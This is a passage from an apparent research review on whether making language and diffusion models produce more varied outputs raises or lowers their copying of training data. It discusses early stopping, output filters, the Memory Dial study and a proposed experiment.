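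Early stopping also prevents copies, but by limiting how long the model trains. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that models memorize less earlier in training, which agrees with Bonnaire and colleagues' results for diffusion models. But a model stopped before it copies whole examples can still overuse the most common parts, as happened in Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments.

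Broader data can increase copying. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on equally large sets of 3D objects, covering from 16 to 100 classes. Models trained on more classes memorized moderately more, perhaps because each class had fewer examples. Earlier work on small photographs found the opposite, but it used at most 2,000 images. Adding variety to a dataset may reduce copying only if the dataset also grows.

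Output filters leave the model unchanged. A filter can compare each output with an index of protected text and block any long match. Changing a few words can defeat an exact comparison, and a new drawing of a protected character may match nothing in the index. If a filter blocks a model's most common output, the second most common could take its place, as happened when Hemlock replaced Tiber.

### Whether the two goals conflict

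Few studies measure both variety and copying while changing only one thing. *Memory Dial* comes close. It trains models on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a second loss, calculated after sharpening the model's probabilities with a temperature of 0.1. As the second loss's share of the mixture rose from 0% to 100%, the models correctly answered more of the questions they had trained on. The average word overlap between outputs for the same prompt also rose, from 0.37 to 0.53.

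More memorization therefore came with less variety, but some of the lost variety was errors. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of France, the ordinary model gave several wrong answers, while a model trained with more of the second loss mostly answered Paris. The gap between how well a model predicted its training text and how well it predicted new text also shrank from 5.70 to 0.58. The paper interprets this as an increase in memorization, but a smaller gap usually means less memorization.

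*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) likewise found that versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that had memorized too much of their fine-tuning data gave much less varied answers than normally fine-tuned ones. Neither study shows what happens to copying when a developer deliberately increases variety.

In theory, restoring variety could lower or raise the risk of copying, depending on how likely the model already was to produce the memorized text. Suppose a model has one memorized answer and 900 new ones, all equally good, and a remedy such as MARA makes them equally likely. If the memorized answer's probability was 10 percent, it falls to about 0.1 percent. If it was 0.001 percent, it rises about a hundredfold to the same level.

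There is indirect evidence that restoring variety could reduce copying, and also that it could increase it. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Kandpal and colleagues found more verbatim training text when the sampling method favoured likely text, so reducing sharpening could both increase variety and reduce copying. But Llama 3.1 8B copied more before post-training than after it, so a remedy that restores a base model's variety might also restore some of its copying. Fine-tuning on human writing carries a particular risk, since training on real novels led models to recite other books in the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments.

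Whether restoring variety changes the risk of copying could also depend on how copying is measured. Ghosh and colleagues found that better learning can lower counterfactual memorization while making models reproduce more strings. For copyright, the number of copied passages in the output matters more than how much each training example contributed.

Some tasks need exact recall and little variety. *Memory Dial* lists sacred texts, standard legal clauses, drug dosages and technical specifications as examples. A model that varied the wording of a dosage could cause harm. Developers may not need to choose one setting for every request, since Chen and colleagues' version of Tulu copies or avoids copying depending on an instruction.

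The missing experiment would start with a model whose training data are public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would apply verbalized sampling, MARA, diverse preference optimization and fine-tuning on human writing separately, then give every version the same creative prompts. They would discard answers below a fixed quality threshold and, in the rest, count the distinct ideas and the runs of at least 50 tokens that match the training data. They would need to report copying per answer as well as per request. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of containing a copied passage, a list of five independent answers has a 4.9 percent chance of containing at least one, even though no single answer is riskier. A second set of prompts would ask for exact quotations, to check whether the remedies make the model worse at recalling text when users want it to.
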